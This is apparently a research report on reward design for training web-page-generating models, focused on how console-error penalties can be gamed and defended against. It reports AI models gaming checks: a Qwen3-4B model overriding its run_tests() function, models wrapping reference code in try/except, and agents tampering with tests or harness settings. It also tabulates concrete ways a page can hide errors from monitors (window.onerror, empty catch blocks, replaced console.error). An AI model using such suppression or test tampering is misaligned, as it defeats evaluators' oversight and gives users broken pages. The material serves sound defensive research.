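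The researchers used the accepted repairs to train models. To test whether confirmation mattered, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on equal-sized sets of examples chosen under different rules. HTMLBench is the benchmark from HTMLCure, which shares several authors with WebWorld.

| Training examples | HTMLBench score | Scripted tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 44.5 | 34.1% |
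| Repairs without browser confirmation | 44.9 | 31.0% |
| Repairs chosen by a vision-language model | 48.0 | 33.4% |
| Confirmed repairs, with no check of earlier features | 46.0 | 31.9% |
| Confirmed repairs, with earlier features checked | 49.3 | 40.6% |

Choosing repairs by appearance raised the overall score by 3.5 points but slightly lowered the share of tests passed. Only the full rule improved that share. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the full rule's 40.6% is well above the other four results.

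The experiment supports testing repairs in the browser but provides little evidence about error messages. WebWorld records the console among several other things, and acceptance depends mainly on whether the repeated actions work. Wu and colleagues report that console errors, dead controls and layout faults became less common after confirmed repairs, but they didn't train a version without the console record.

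TeleGen could add a similar check with almost no extra work, because WebVoyager already repeats every task after the repair. The harness could keep the original site whenever the repaired one passed fewer tasks. The final score would then need to come from a separate set of tasks, since the current ones would have guided both the repair and the choice between the two sites.

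## Pages that hide their own errors

A model can avoid a penalty for logged errors by writing code that works or by keeping its errors out of the log. Version D of the booking page hides errors with an empty `catch` block. This is error suppression, which stops the browser from reporting an error but doesn't fix its cause.

Suppression can take a single line. Suppose version E, whose menu and calendar are dead, began with this one:

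```js
window.onerror = () => true;
```

The browser would now treat every uncaught exception on the page as handled. According to MDN, such an error doesn't appear in the console, but the script that threw it still stops, so the menu and calendar still wouldn't work. If the harness relied on the console, WebGen-R1's reward would rise from 4.1 to 4.2 and AesCode's execution score from 0.67 to 1. The same line works on any page, whatever the bug, so a model could probably learn to add it more easily than it could learn to debug.

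### Handling an error and hiding it

A `catch` block doesn't always hide a fault. Around the two failing lines of version E, an empty one repairs the page:

```js
try {
  const saved = JSON.parse(localStorage.getItem("stay"));
  document.getElementById("date").textContent = saved.date;
} catch (error) {}
```

On a first visit, the second line inside the block still throws an exception, but the script keeps running and makes the menu and calendar work. The guest sees the default date, May 3, and loses nothing. In version D, a block that is also empty leaves the guest without a booking.

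A page handles an error legitimately, rather than suppressing it, if it gives the user a working alternative, such as the default date, or an honest message, such as "We couldn't take your booking. Please call the hotel." Some parts of a page, like C's visitor counter, can also fail silently without harm because the user never needed them. A contributor to WebKit's bug tracker likewise argued that failing to load a component that may or may not be present isn't a true error.

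Reporting an error doesn't fix the feature, though. If D's `catch` block displayed the message above, guests would see it on every click, because the price would still be text. A harness should take points off for the missing booking. But this version would be better than D, because D's guests may wait for a confirmation that never comes.

Penalizing exceptions can even discourage error reporting. After showing its message, the code could call `reportError(error)`, which makes the browser report the error as if nothing had caught it. The hotel's programmers would then find out about the fault, but a harness that counts exceptions would score this page below D.

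### What each route hides

Under WHATWG's HTML standard, a page can cancel the `error` event for an uncaught exception by calling `preventDefault()` or by returning true from `window.onerror`, much as it can cancel the event for a promise rejection. The error then counts as handled, and only unhandled errors may go on to the developer console. A later WHATWG pull request rewrote the procedure, but according to its notes, the changes were not intended to modify existing behavior.

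Browsers mostly follow this rule. In WebKit's test suite, the expected output in *window-onerror15-expected.txt* has no console message after a page cancels an error. A Firefox test on Searchfox, a site for searching browser source code, checks for the same behavior. But according to a Mozilla bug report, Chrome leaves canceled promise rejections out of the console while Firefox kept printing them, and one user could still reproduce this in Firefox 112. The same page could therefore have a clean log in Chrome and an error in Firefox.

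Many harnesses listen to the DevTools Protocol instead of reading the console. Chromium's source describes `Runtime.exceptionThrown` as the event for an exception that was "thrown and unhandled". D's code catches its exception, so the event doesn't fire. It probably doesn't fire for a canceled error either, if Chromium uses "unhandled" in the same sense as the HTML standard, but the protocol's documentation doesn't define the word. A harness developer can test this with a two-line page that cancels all errors and then throws one.

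The protocol also lets the browser withdraw a reported promise rejection if the page attaches a handler late. Chrome DevTools' *Runtime Domain* lists the event for this, `exceptionRevoked`, which gives the earlier exception's number and a reason. If a harness subtracts withdrawn exceptions from its count, a page can remove a rejection from the count by attaching an empty handler a moment after the failure. A harness that keeps both events can still examine what happened.

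A page can replace the console's functions, for example with `console.error = () => {}`. The protocol issues `consoleAPICalled` only when code calls the real function, so a harness won't receive messages sent to the replacement. This hides only messages from the page's own code. The browser reports uncaught exceptions and failed downloads without using the page's `console.error`, so it would still log version B's TypeError. If the page calls `console.clear()`, a harness that records messages as they arrive keeps the earlier ones and also receives an event for the call.

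When a page displays its errors or sends them to a server, the browser still logs them unless the page also catches or cancels them. An example from MDN copies each error into a text box and leaves the event uncanceled, so the browser still reports it. In WHATWG's *onerror and onunhandledrejection/onrejectionhandled could use some nice developer-friendly examples* (2016), a developer suggests an example that sends errors to a server with `navigator.sendBeacon`. Even if the page keeps an error out of the log, the harness can find the text on the page or the outgoing request.

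Invented data are more harmful, because they give the user false information. Suppose the hotel page asks a server for the room price:

```js
let price;
try {
  const reply = await fetch("/api/price");
  price = (await reply.json()).price;
} catch (error) {
  price = 120;
}
```

If the server has no such address and sends back an HTML error page, parsing fails and the guest sees €120, which the model made up. There is no uncaught exception, but the network log contains the 404. Failed downloads are harder to hide than exceptions. The WebKit contributor who wanted to silence them tried canceling a missing image's `error` event, but the console message still appeared. However, a model can keep both logs clean by writing €120 straight into the page and never sending the request.

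A page can also fail after the harness stops recording, for example because a timer starts the calendar late or the page doesn't set it up until someone clicks. The delay may not be meant to hide errors, since programmers often postpone work to make a page load faster.

Leaving a feature out, as in version F, or replacing it with a picture is the surest way to avoid an error.

| Route | Chrome's console | Protocol's exception event | What a harness can still detect |
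|---|---|---|---|
| Empty `catch` block | Nothing | None | The caught exception, through the debugger |
| Canceled `error` event | Nothing | Probably none | The event itself, with an earlier listener |
| Replaced `console.error` | Only the browser's own reports | Still sent | The replaced function |
| Error caught, then shown or sent elsewhere | Nothing | None | Text on the page or an outgoing request |
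| Invented data after a failed request | The failed download | None | The 404 in the network log |
| Failure after recording ends | Nothing in time | None in time | The error, with a longer wait or a click |
| Feature left out | Nothing | None | The missing result, with a test of the feature |

### Whether trained models do this

No published study appears to show a model learning to suppress console errors because its reward penalized them. A simple test would be to count empty `catch` blocks and canceled errors in the model's pages before and after training.

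Among web systems, *ReLook* (2025) explicitly guards against reward hacking by giving a page zero reward if any required screenshot is invalid, so that plausible but malformed code can't earn points from its vision-language judge. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80% during training. D's screenshots are valid, so D would pass this guard, and the result is not evidence about suppression.

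Swallowed exceptions do turn up in other programming tasks. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors, to replace reference code in the PyTorch library. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often reused the reference code, either by copying it or by wrapping it in `try` and `except`, Python's version of `try` and `catch`. A wrapper like this can try the model's own kernel and silently fall back on the reference code if the kernel fails. The program would still return the right answer, so by the test above this might count as legitimate handling. But the model's task was to write the kernel, and it was rewarded for one that didn't work.

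Kevin's developers explain that reward hacking tends to appear when a task is too hard for the model. If every honest attempt fails, a hacked one may be the only attempt with a positive reward. In a group of 16 attempts scored 1 or 0, a hack that is the only success gets a GRPO advantage of +3.87. If eight honest attempts also succeed, its advantage is only +0.88. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which found another shortcut. It optimized simple operations and left difficult ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch, much as a model generating a web page might build the menu and leave out the calendar.

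An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, shows how quickly training can teach a model to disable a check. Researchers trained the model with GRPO on medium and hard Leetcode programming problems. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer, but the researchers had left a loophole that let the model's code define its own `run_tests()` and replace the real one.

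Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of attempts. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. Afterwards, in 79% of evaluation attempts, its answer failed the real tests but passed a test function it had written itself. In another 14%, the answer was correct but the model still replaced the function. A model trained without the loophole almost never did this.

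Some of the replacement functions worked much like a silenced console. They returned immediately, printed results without checking them, or compared values in a way that never raised an error. But the reward for hacking was much larger than it would be for a web model. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, and a successful hack earned 3.5. Under WebGen-R1's reward, hiding an error adds only 0.1, though GRPO can magnify that difference among pages with equal visual grades. The prompt also named the test function, while a web model might have to learn by trial and error that logged messages lower its reward.

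In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team found tampering in more realistic work. The team used an automated reviewer to examine how a model called Qwen-Turbo fixed bugs in real software projects during training.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Changing the tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test harness or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% |
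| Tailoring the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Changing the tests includes weakening a check or marking a test to be skipped, which is similar to an empty `catch` block. Changing the harness includes altering time limits or the selection of tests, which is similar to ending the recording early. Both kinds of change were associated with a lower pass rate. The Qwen Team thinks tampering was less rewarding because the team had already closed several known loopholes. The model may also have tampered mostly when it was stuck, in which case the pass rate would be low even if tampering helped. Some changes to tests may have been a legitimate part of the fix.

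Reports from other training projects describe models copying answers more often than disabling checks. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models recovered fixes from a project's version history or copied code from leftover build files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that downloaded published fixes. Its developers added training examples in which the original mistake stays recognizable in the reasoning and is openly corrected, and found this improved the model's alignment.

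### Defenses, their costs and their false alarms

The cheapest defense is to install listeners before any of the page's code runs. Playwright can insert a script like this one, where `record` is a function that passes a line of text to the harness:

```js
{
  const later = setTimeout;
  const send = record;
  window.addEventListener("error", event => {
    later(() => send(event.message + ", canceled: " + event.defaultPrevented));
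  });
}
```

This listener receives each `error` event before the page's own handlers do, so the page can't cancel the event first. The short delay lets the script record whether the page canceled it afterwards. A similar listener can cover promise rejections. The method adds almost no overhead per page, but it can't detect D, because a caught exception doesn't cause an `error` event. It also gets little detail about errors in some scripts from other sites, because the HTML standard has browsers replace the message with "Script error." and set the line number to zero.

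Flagging canceled error events causes false alarms on pages that show an honest error message and then cancel the event. A harness can reduce these false alarms by testing the feature when an error is canceled, instead of deducting points automatically.

The script keeps private copies of `setTimeout` and `record` because the page can replace both. The loophole in the Qwen3-4B experiment also arose because the model's code and the test function ran in one program. *Maco-RL* now isolates the protected test files and restores them, so the model's changes can't affect the score. A web harness can likewise keep its tests and expected results outside the page.

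The harness can use the debugger to detect D's exception. The protocol's `setPauseOnExceptions` command can make the browser pause at caught exceptions as well as uncaught ones. At each pause, the browser sends the call stack, and the harness saves it and resumes execution. The record would show D's TypeError directly after the click on "Book".

Every stop takes time. If a game catches one exception per frame at 60 frames a second, and each stop lasts 5 milliseconds, the game loses 300 milliseconds of every second, so the harness should measure timings in a separate run. False alarms are also common, because working code often catches exceptions on purpose, for example to check whether text is valid JSON. The repaired version of E would produce a false alarm on every first visit. A caught exception is much better evidence when it follows a click and the expected result doesn't appear. TeleGen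 gets similar information by adding logging code to `catch` blocks, but that requires calls to a model.

Another defense is to cause a failure deliberately. *AppBench*, a Stanford course project by McLaughlin, Mo and colleagues that tested seven coding systems, includes a tool that intercepts a page's data requests and breaks them to see how the interface handles the error. On the hotel page, the harness could make the booking request fail and then press "Book". If the page showed "Booked for 3 May" instead of a message such as "Please try again", the confirmation would be false.

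The same method can expose invented data. The harness first answers the price request with an unusual figure, such as €137, and checks whether the page shows it. It then reloads the page and blocks the request. If the page shows a price the harness didn't supply, such as €120, the model probably made it up. If the page shows €137 the first time and "Price unavailable" the second, it handles the failure properly.

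Each fault needs at least one more page load. With three faults per page and five seconds per load, the 102,400 sites that WebGen-R1's training may have scored would take another 427 hours of browser time, or about 8.5 hours with 50 browsers running at once. The method doesn't help with pages that make no requests. It can also wrongly flag a page that retries a failed request after the harness has stopped monitoring it, or one that shows an older price and labels it as such. A blocked visitor counter shouldn't lead to any message. The harness also has to exclude the errors it caused from the page's score.

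Static checks can look for empty `catch` blocks, promise handlers such as `.catch(() => {})`, canceled errors and code that overwrites `console.error`. They run in a fraction of a second, but they would flag both D and the repaired version of E. They should skip standard libraries, whose empty `catch` blocks the model didn't write. A model can also get around a simple check by putting a meaningless line inside the block. Kevin's developers could give zero to every answer that used PyTorch's functional operators, because the task was to replace them, but a ban on `catch` blocks would penalize many good web pages.

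A check that misses some cases may leave suppression profitable. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the researchers tried penalizing attempts that a monitor flagged as hacks, with a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer. When they limited the monitor to 90% accuracy, a hack still earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

points on average, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. One run learned to hack anyway, and the average hacking rate after training was 15%. Less accurate monitors also tended to leave the model worse at programming, probably because they penalized honest solutions.

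Suppose a page loses p points for a logged error and q points if a check catches it hiding one, and the check catches a fraction d of hidden errors. Hiding an error then loses d × q points on average, so q must be greater than p/d for hiding to lower the expected score. If the deduction for a logged error is 0.2 and the check catches half of the hidden ones, the deduction for hiding has to exceed 0.4. A page with a harmless `catch` block would lose the same amount if the check flagged it.

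Models may also find new shortcuts during training. After each stretch of training, the Qwen Team samples attempts, has an agent look for new shortcuts and adds them to its monitor's list. Across three programming benchmarks, the share of tasks solved without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, while the share solved with one fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The total share solved fell from 68.79% to 61.09%, so anyone looking only at test results would have thought the monitor made the model worse. However, the same monitor guided the training and produced these figures, so a shortcut it couldn't recognize would count as a legitimate solution.

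Behavior tests make it unnecessary to recognize suppression. The booking test from the worked example already fails D, and changing the log can't help a model pass it. A similar test can detect a calendar that fails late, if the test uses the calendar after the delay.

Deciding what each page should do takes the most work. A script runs in seconds, but someone has to write it, and a test that checks for "Booked" may fail a working page that displays "Reservation confirmed". McLaughlin and colleagues found that tests written in advance were brittle and limited, while tests that a model generated on the spot varied too much and soon broke down. The team settled on a separate script for each request, with a browser agent for the parts that are hard to specify.

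When a page should send the booking to a server, the harness needs to check more than the confirmation. It can supply a small server and check that the booking arrives with the right date.

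## How the reward rules compare, and how much weight an error should carry

WebGen-R1 gives a small bonus for a clean log, and AesCode, the slide and dashboard system by Gao and colleagues, takes points off for each uncaught exception. Four other training systems make little or no use of the browser's log, although two of them check for code that doesn't run.

### What the other systems count as an error

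Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained two small models on a weighted sum of scores for execution, appearance and interaction. Their dataset is called AesCode-358K, but their training system is different from Gao and colleagues' AesCode. The execution score is 1 or −1, depending on whether the HTML passes a basic syntax check by a program called HTMLHint. The harness doesn't run the page to compute this score, so exceptions don't count. The researchers chose a syntax check because browsers tolerate so many mistakes in HTML that a strict execution test would be unsuitable. The six booking pages have nearly the same HTML, so they would almost certainly all pass or all fail, and E's exception at load would make no difference.

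If the HTML passes, GPT-5 grades a screenshot, and a browser agent built on WebVoyager tries the controls it considers most relevant. The interaction score is the number of attempts that worked, judged from screenshots taken before and after each one. The agent could catch B, D and F this way. A working control also scores zero if the agent fails to operate it, which the researchers partly defend by arguing that such a control may be badly designed. However, WebVoyager got stuck on an ordinary dropdown list in TeleGen's tests, which is a reason to doubt that defence.

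After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model's pages averaged 1.04 successful interactions, compared with 0.71 when the reward came from a judge that read only the code. The two rewards differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trying the controls.

The gate in *ReLook* requires only valid screenshots at load and one and two seconds later, so all six booking pages would pass it. Adding the gate raised the average score on 300 tasks from 24.89 to 25.84 out of 100, a small gain even for an average of three runs.

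Extending this gate to console errors would probably work poorly, because the sandbox itself can cause them. The paper describes a security policy that forbids inline scripts (JavaScript written inside the HTML file), and Chrome logs an error when it blocks one. If the description is accurate, almost every interactive single-file page would log an error that users outside the sandbox would never encounter.

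Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, use a sum with four parts:

R = 0.6 × vision + 0.3 × interaction + 0.1 × code + penalties

The code part gives small bonuses for features such as event handling and applies penalties, including 0.2 for invalid output. The vision judge gives zero to a page that is blank or displays a build or runtime error.

The interaction score is the share of actions that succeed when a vision model proposes them based on the finished page and the harness tries them. An action fails if error words appear, an exception occurs or nothing observable changes. The paper doesn't specify whether this means an exception in the page or in the automation tool. B would fail either way, because its confirmation stays empty. The difference would matter for a "Book" button that writes the confirmation and then calls a missing visitor counter. The guest gets the booking,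 but the click might still count as a failure.

Since the proposed actions come from the page itself, a model can avoid a failed calendar test by leaving out the calendar.

Adding the interaction and code parts to a vision-only reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 38.79% to 41.80% and cut the share of pages that failed to build from 41.42% to 36.10%. Dividing each score by the share of pages that built gives about 66% with vision alone and 65% with the full reward. If pages that failed to build had as many tests as the rest, the whole gain came from more pages building. The same calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model gives 56% for both rewards.

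Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called WebCatalyst, mostly on requests for browser games. An agent interacts with each page for up to eight turns. One judge compares the screenshots from before and after each action, and a second judge combines the first one's findings into a score from 0 to 100.

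Neither judge gets console messages, page exceptions or failed requests. An action's record can include an error, but only if it came from the automation, such as a click it couldn't carry out.

The harness does connect to Chrome's debugger, but it uses the connection to trace which functions run during successful actions, so that training can give those parts of the code more credit. The researchers leave out failed actions because the fault may lie in code the model never wrote, as in Version F, and then the trace contains no line to blame. Listening for exceptions over the same connection would take little extra work.

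WebCatalyst's second judge can also cap a page's score, depending on what the user can't do:

| Fault | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| The page is blank or has crashed | 0 to 10 |
| No main interaction works | 20 |
| The control that starts the main activity is dead | 35 |
| The main function is blocked | 60 |
| A prominent feature is missing or dead | 70 |

To test their judge, the researchers used more than 70 generated pages themselves and scored them without knowing which model had written each. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores correlated with theirs at 0.065 when it read only the source code, and at 0.309 when it also had screenshots and a checklist. The interactive judge's scores correlated at 0.812 when it ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and at 0.613 when it ran on a much weaker model. The pages came from only ten requests, but the gap is large. No version of the judge had the console log, so the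 test can't show what the log would have added.

### Scoring the six booking pages

The next table applies four simplified rules to the booking pages, using illustrative numbers. The visual judge gives version A 3.5 out of 5 and the others 4.5. The weight γ is 1, ten times WebGen-R1's value, to make the effects easier to see.

- **Gate:** the visual grade, or zero if the log contains any error.
- **Binary bonus:** the visual grade, plus γ if the log contains no errors.
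- **Exponential penalty:** the visual grade plus γ × exp(−0.4 × N), where N counts uncaught exceptions and ignores failed downloads.
- **Interaction score:** the visual grade plus γ times the share of three actions that work: opening the menu, picking a date and pressing "Book".

Where two numbers appear, the first is the score at load and the second is the score after one click on "Book".

| Version | Works for the guest? | Gate | Binary bonus | Exponential penalty | Interaction score |
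|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B | No, "Book" fails | 4.5 → 0 | 5.5 → 4.5 | 5.5 → 5.17 | 5.17 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| D | No, "Book" fails | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.17 |
| E | Partly, menu and calendar are dead | 0 | 4.5 | 5.17 | 4.83 |
| F | No, nothing works | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

With the binary bonus, the three pages that can't take a booking score 5.5 at load, while the two that work score 4.5. Clicking lowers only B's score. Changing the bonus weight γ can't correct this ranking. A and F both have clean logs, so F stays one point ahead of A at any weight. F leads C by exactly γ, so a larger bonus widens that gap.

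The gate gives C no reward because of its missing visitor counter. The exponential penalty gives C some reward, but only the same amount as D and F.

Only the interaction score puts C alone in first place. It still wrongly ranks A below B, because A loses a whole point for its looks while B loses only a third of a point for a "Book" button that doesn't work. A would rank above B only if γ were above 3.

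WebUIProof's real weights have a similar problem. If we convert the visual grades to 0.7 and 0.9 out of 1 and count only vision and interaction, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.74. A, the working page, would win only if the interaction weight rose from 0.3 to more than 0.36. When Tsai and colleagues shifted weight from vision to interaction, the share of pages on which every proposed action worked rose from about 28% to 37%, but the visual scores fell.

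WebCatalyst reports the same conflict. Training on its interactive judge alone raised the function score for games from 56.1 to 60.5 but lowered the appearance score from 81.5 to 71.3. Also subtracting points from pages that looked clearly worse than a reference page made by GPT-5.5 raised appearance to 82.3 but lowered function to 58.2.

A cap removes the need to find the right γ. If the judge treated booking as the main function, B and D could score at most 60 out of 100 however good they looked, and A would beat them with any score above 60.

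### How much evidence an error provides

How much an error should lower a page's score depends on how often errors appear on broken pages and on working pages. No published study of generated pages has measured both rates, so the percentages in this calculation are illustrative.

Suppose 40 of 100 pages are broken, and errors appear on half of the broken pages (20) and a fifth of the working ones (12). Of the 32 pages with errors, 20 are broken, so an error raises the chance that a page is broken from 40% to 62.5%. Of the 68 pages with clean logs, 20 are also broken, so a clean log lowers that chance only to 29%.

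A reasonable reward subtracts the expected harm. If a certain fault deserves a deduction of L points, the gap between a page with an error and a page with a clean log should be

deduction = L × (chance of a fault with an error − chance of a fault with a clean log)

Here the penalty for an error in the log should be L × (0.625 − 0.294), or about a third of L. If a dead "Book" button should take 3 points off the 5-point visual score, a logged error should take off about 1, which is the γ in the table. Under the same assumptions, WebGen-R1's penalty of 0.1 would suit a fault that should take off only 0.3 points. A gate scores any page with an error as worthless.

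The formula assumes that the visual grade gives no information about whether the page works. It's also right only on average, since C would still wrongly lose a point.

The result changes a lot with the rates. Each row below keeps 40% of pages broken.

| Illustrative case | Errors on broken pages | Errors on working pages | Broken, given an error | Broken, given a clean log | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
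| Any error | 50% | 20% | 62.5% | 29% | 0.33 × L |
| Only exceptions just after a click | 50% | 2% | 94% | 25% | 0.69 × L |
| Broken pages learn to hide errors | 10% | 20% | 25% | 43% | −0.18 × L |
| All pages hide errors equally often | 10% | 4% | 62.5% | 38% | 0.24 × L |

The second row supports counting exceptions and 404s separately. If working pages rarely throw an exception when someone clicks, an exception should carry about twice the weight of an error not sorted by type. Error rates as close as the 57% for reported bugs and 47% for live websites would support a deduction of only about a tenth of L.

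In the third row, training has taught the model to hide errors on broken pages. Only 4 broken pages now log an error, compared with 12 working pages, so an error is evidence that the page works. The formula gives a negative deduction, which means the harness should stop penalizing errors. Penalizing them would push the model toward broken pages.

In the fourth row, working and broken pages hide errors equally often, so an error is as strong a sign of a broken page as before but appears less often. The third row may be closer to what training would produce. One line of code can silence an exception, but a failed download is hard to hide. If broken pages mostly throw exceptions and working pages mostly have harmless 404s like C's, hiding errors would remove the useful ones and leave the false alarms.

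Developers can check for this by running behavior tests on a sample of pages periodically during training. With 100 pages, the two rates in the first row would have standard errors of about 8 and 5 percentage points. That's precise enough to detect a fall from 50% to 10%, provided the tests are reliable.

An error should also carry less weight when the harness already tests the page. Suppose a test catches 90% of broken pages and wrongly fails 10% of working ones. Of the 58 pages that pass, 4 are broken. If errors remain as common as in the first row, 16% of the passing pages with an error are broken, compared with 4% of those without. The deduction for an error should then be about 0.11 × L, a third of what it would be without the test. For pages that fail the test, it should be about 0.15 × L.

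Even these figures may be too high, because they are calculated as if the test and the log were independent evidence. B's confirmation stays empty because of the exception, so deducting the full amount for both would count one fault twice.

### Comparing the rules

The last column but one shows how many points E would gain in the example by hiding its single exception.

| Rule | Severity | False alarms | Double counting | Gain from hiding | Added cost |
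|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Every error is a total failure | C loses everything | None, since other scores no longer count | 4.5 | Almost none, and can save a call to the judge |
| Binary bonus | One error counts as much as five | C loses γ | Likely if the judge also penalizes the fault | 1 | Almost none |
| Exponential penalty | Depends on the number of exceptions | Ignores C's 404 | Likely if the judge also penalizes the fault | 0.33 | Almost none |
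| Interaction score | Depends on which actions fail | Working controls that the test can't operate | Possible if several actions test one fault | None | A script's few seconds, or an agent's fee |
| Log as a prompt to test further | Decided by the further test | Cost an extra test | None, since the log deducts nothing | Escapes the extra test | Only for the pages tested |

### When a gate makes sense

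If a project doesn't build or the browser can't render it, a visual judge has nothing to grade. A gate that rejects such output first prevents the judge from rewarding it by mistake and avoids an unnecessary call to the judge. WebUIProof's training harness rejects code that is almost certainly invalid before trying to build it, such as code with no main component. Without this filter, the final model's build failures rose from 36.1% to 49.5%, and its score fell from 41.80% to 39.00%.

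A gate on console errors is much harder to defend. Among the 100 illustrative pages, it would reject 20 broken and 12 working ones, which would raise the share of working pages only from 60% to 71%. That might be acceptable for choosing training examples, where discarding a working page does little harm. But in reinforcement learning, the model would get a reward of zero for a fifth of its working pages.

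The gate also creates a large incentive to hide errors. If a check for suppression catches half of the hidden errors, then by the rule from the previous section, the deduction for hiding must exceed 4.5/0.5, or 9 points. E's visual grade is only 4.5, so the harness would have to give some pages negative rewards.

Even a gate on rendering can leave the model with nothing to learn from. ReLook acknowledges that zero rewards for failed renders can make useful rewards scarce early in training, when only about 40% of pages rendered. If every request had that success rate and the attempts were independent, all eight attempts in a group would fail less than 2% of the time. For a hard request with a 5% success rate, they would all fail 66% of the time. The gate therefore removes the most guidance on hard requests, where the model needs it most. To address the scarcity, ReLook adds an explicit instruction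 to write code that a browser can run.

### Graded penalties and what they teach

Penalties of different sizes let the model learn from partial progress, and they limit the effect of a false alarm. In the example, one harmless exception lowers the score by a third of a point under the exponential rule and by all 4.5 points under the gate.

Choosing what to grade is difficult. WebCatalyst's caps measure severity better than a count of exceptions does, because they depend on which activities the user can't complete. Its judge is also instructed not to apply a cap when the agent mostly missed its targets, or when the page correctly refused an invalid move. Gathering this evidence still requires an agent to interact with the page, which adds to the cost of grading.

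Any penalty can also teach a model to avoid the activity that leads to it. ReLook's model writes a page, gets comments from a vision-language model and revises its work. The developers first subtracted points when a revision was worse than the previous version, but the model learned to revise less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepted only revisions that scored higher, allowing up to ten new attempts each time. With this rule, the average score rose from 25.84 to 27.88.

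The paper doesn't report how far the number of revisions fell under the penalty. Revising isn't the same as writing interactive features, but the incentive is similar, since a model can avoid the exceptions a calendar might throw by not including one.

### Using the log to decide what to test

A harness can also deduct nothing for an error and use it only as a reason to test the page more thoroughly. C would keep its full score once the test showed that booking worked. B's exception would lead to a test that fails, and B would lose points for the missing confirmation.

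WebCatalyst's agent and judges cost about $0.34 per page, so testing 100 pages would cost about $34. Testing only the 32 illustrative pages with errors would cost about $11.

But those tests could find at most 20 of the 40 broken pages. D and F would never be tested, and E could go untested if its code hid the exception. Testing a random quarter of the clean pages would bring the cost to about $16 and the number of broken pages tested to 25. A page whose code hid its error would still go untested three times out of four.

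The saving is also hard to combine with GRPO, because comparing tested attempts with untested ones is unfair. A broken page loses points if it is tested but keeps its full visual grade if it isn't. The harness could test the whole group whenever one attempt logs an error. But with errors on 32% of pages and eight independent attempts per request, it would have to test about 95% of the groups.

A cheaper arrangement is to run a short script on every page and use the agent only for pages that pass the script but log an error. The script's result sets the basic score, so hiding an exception can't raise D's score. In the illustrative sample, the agent would examine about 13 pages in 100, at a cost of roughly $4. Most would be working pages like C, but they would also include the hotel page that displays "Booked for 3 May" after its request to the server returns a 404.
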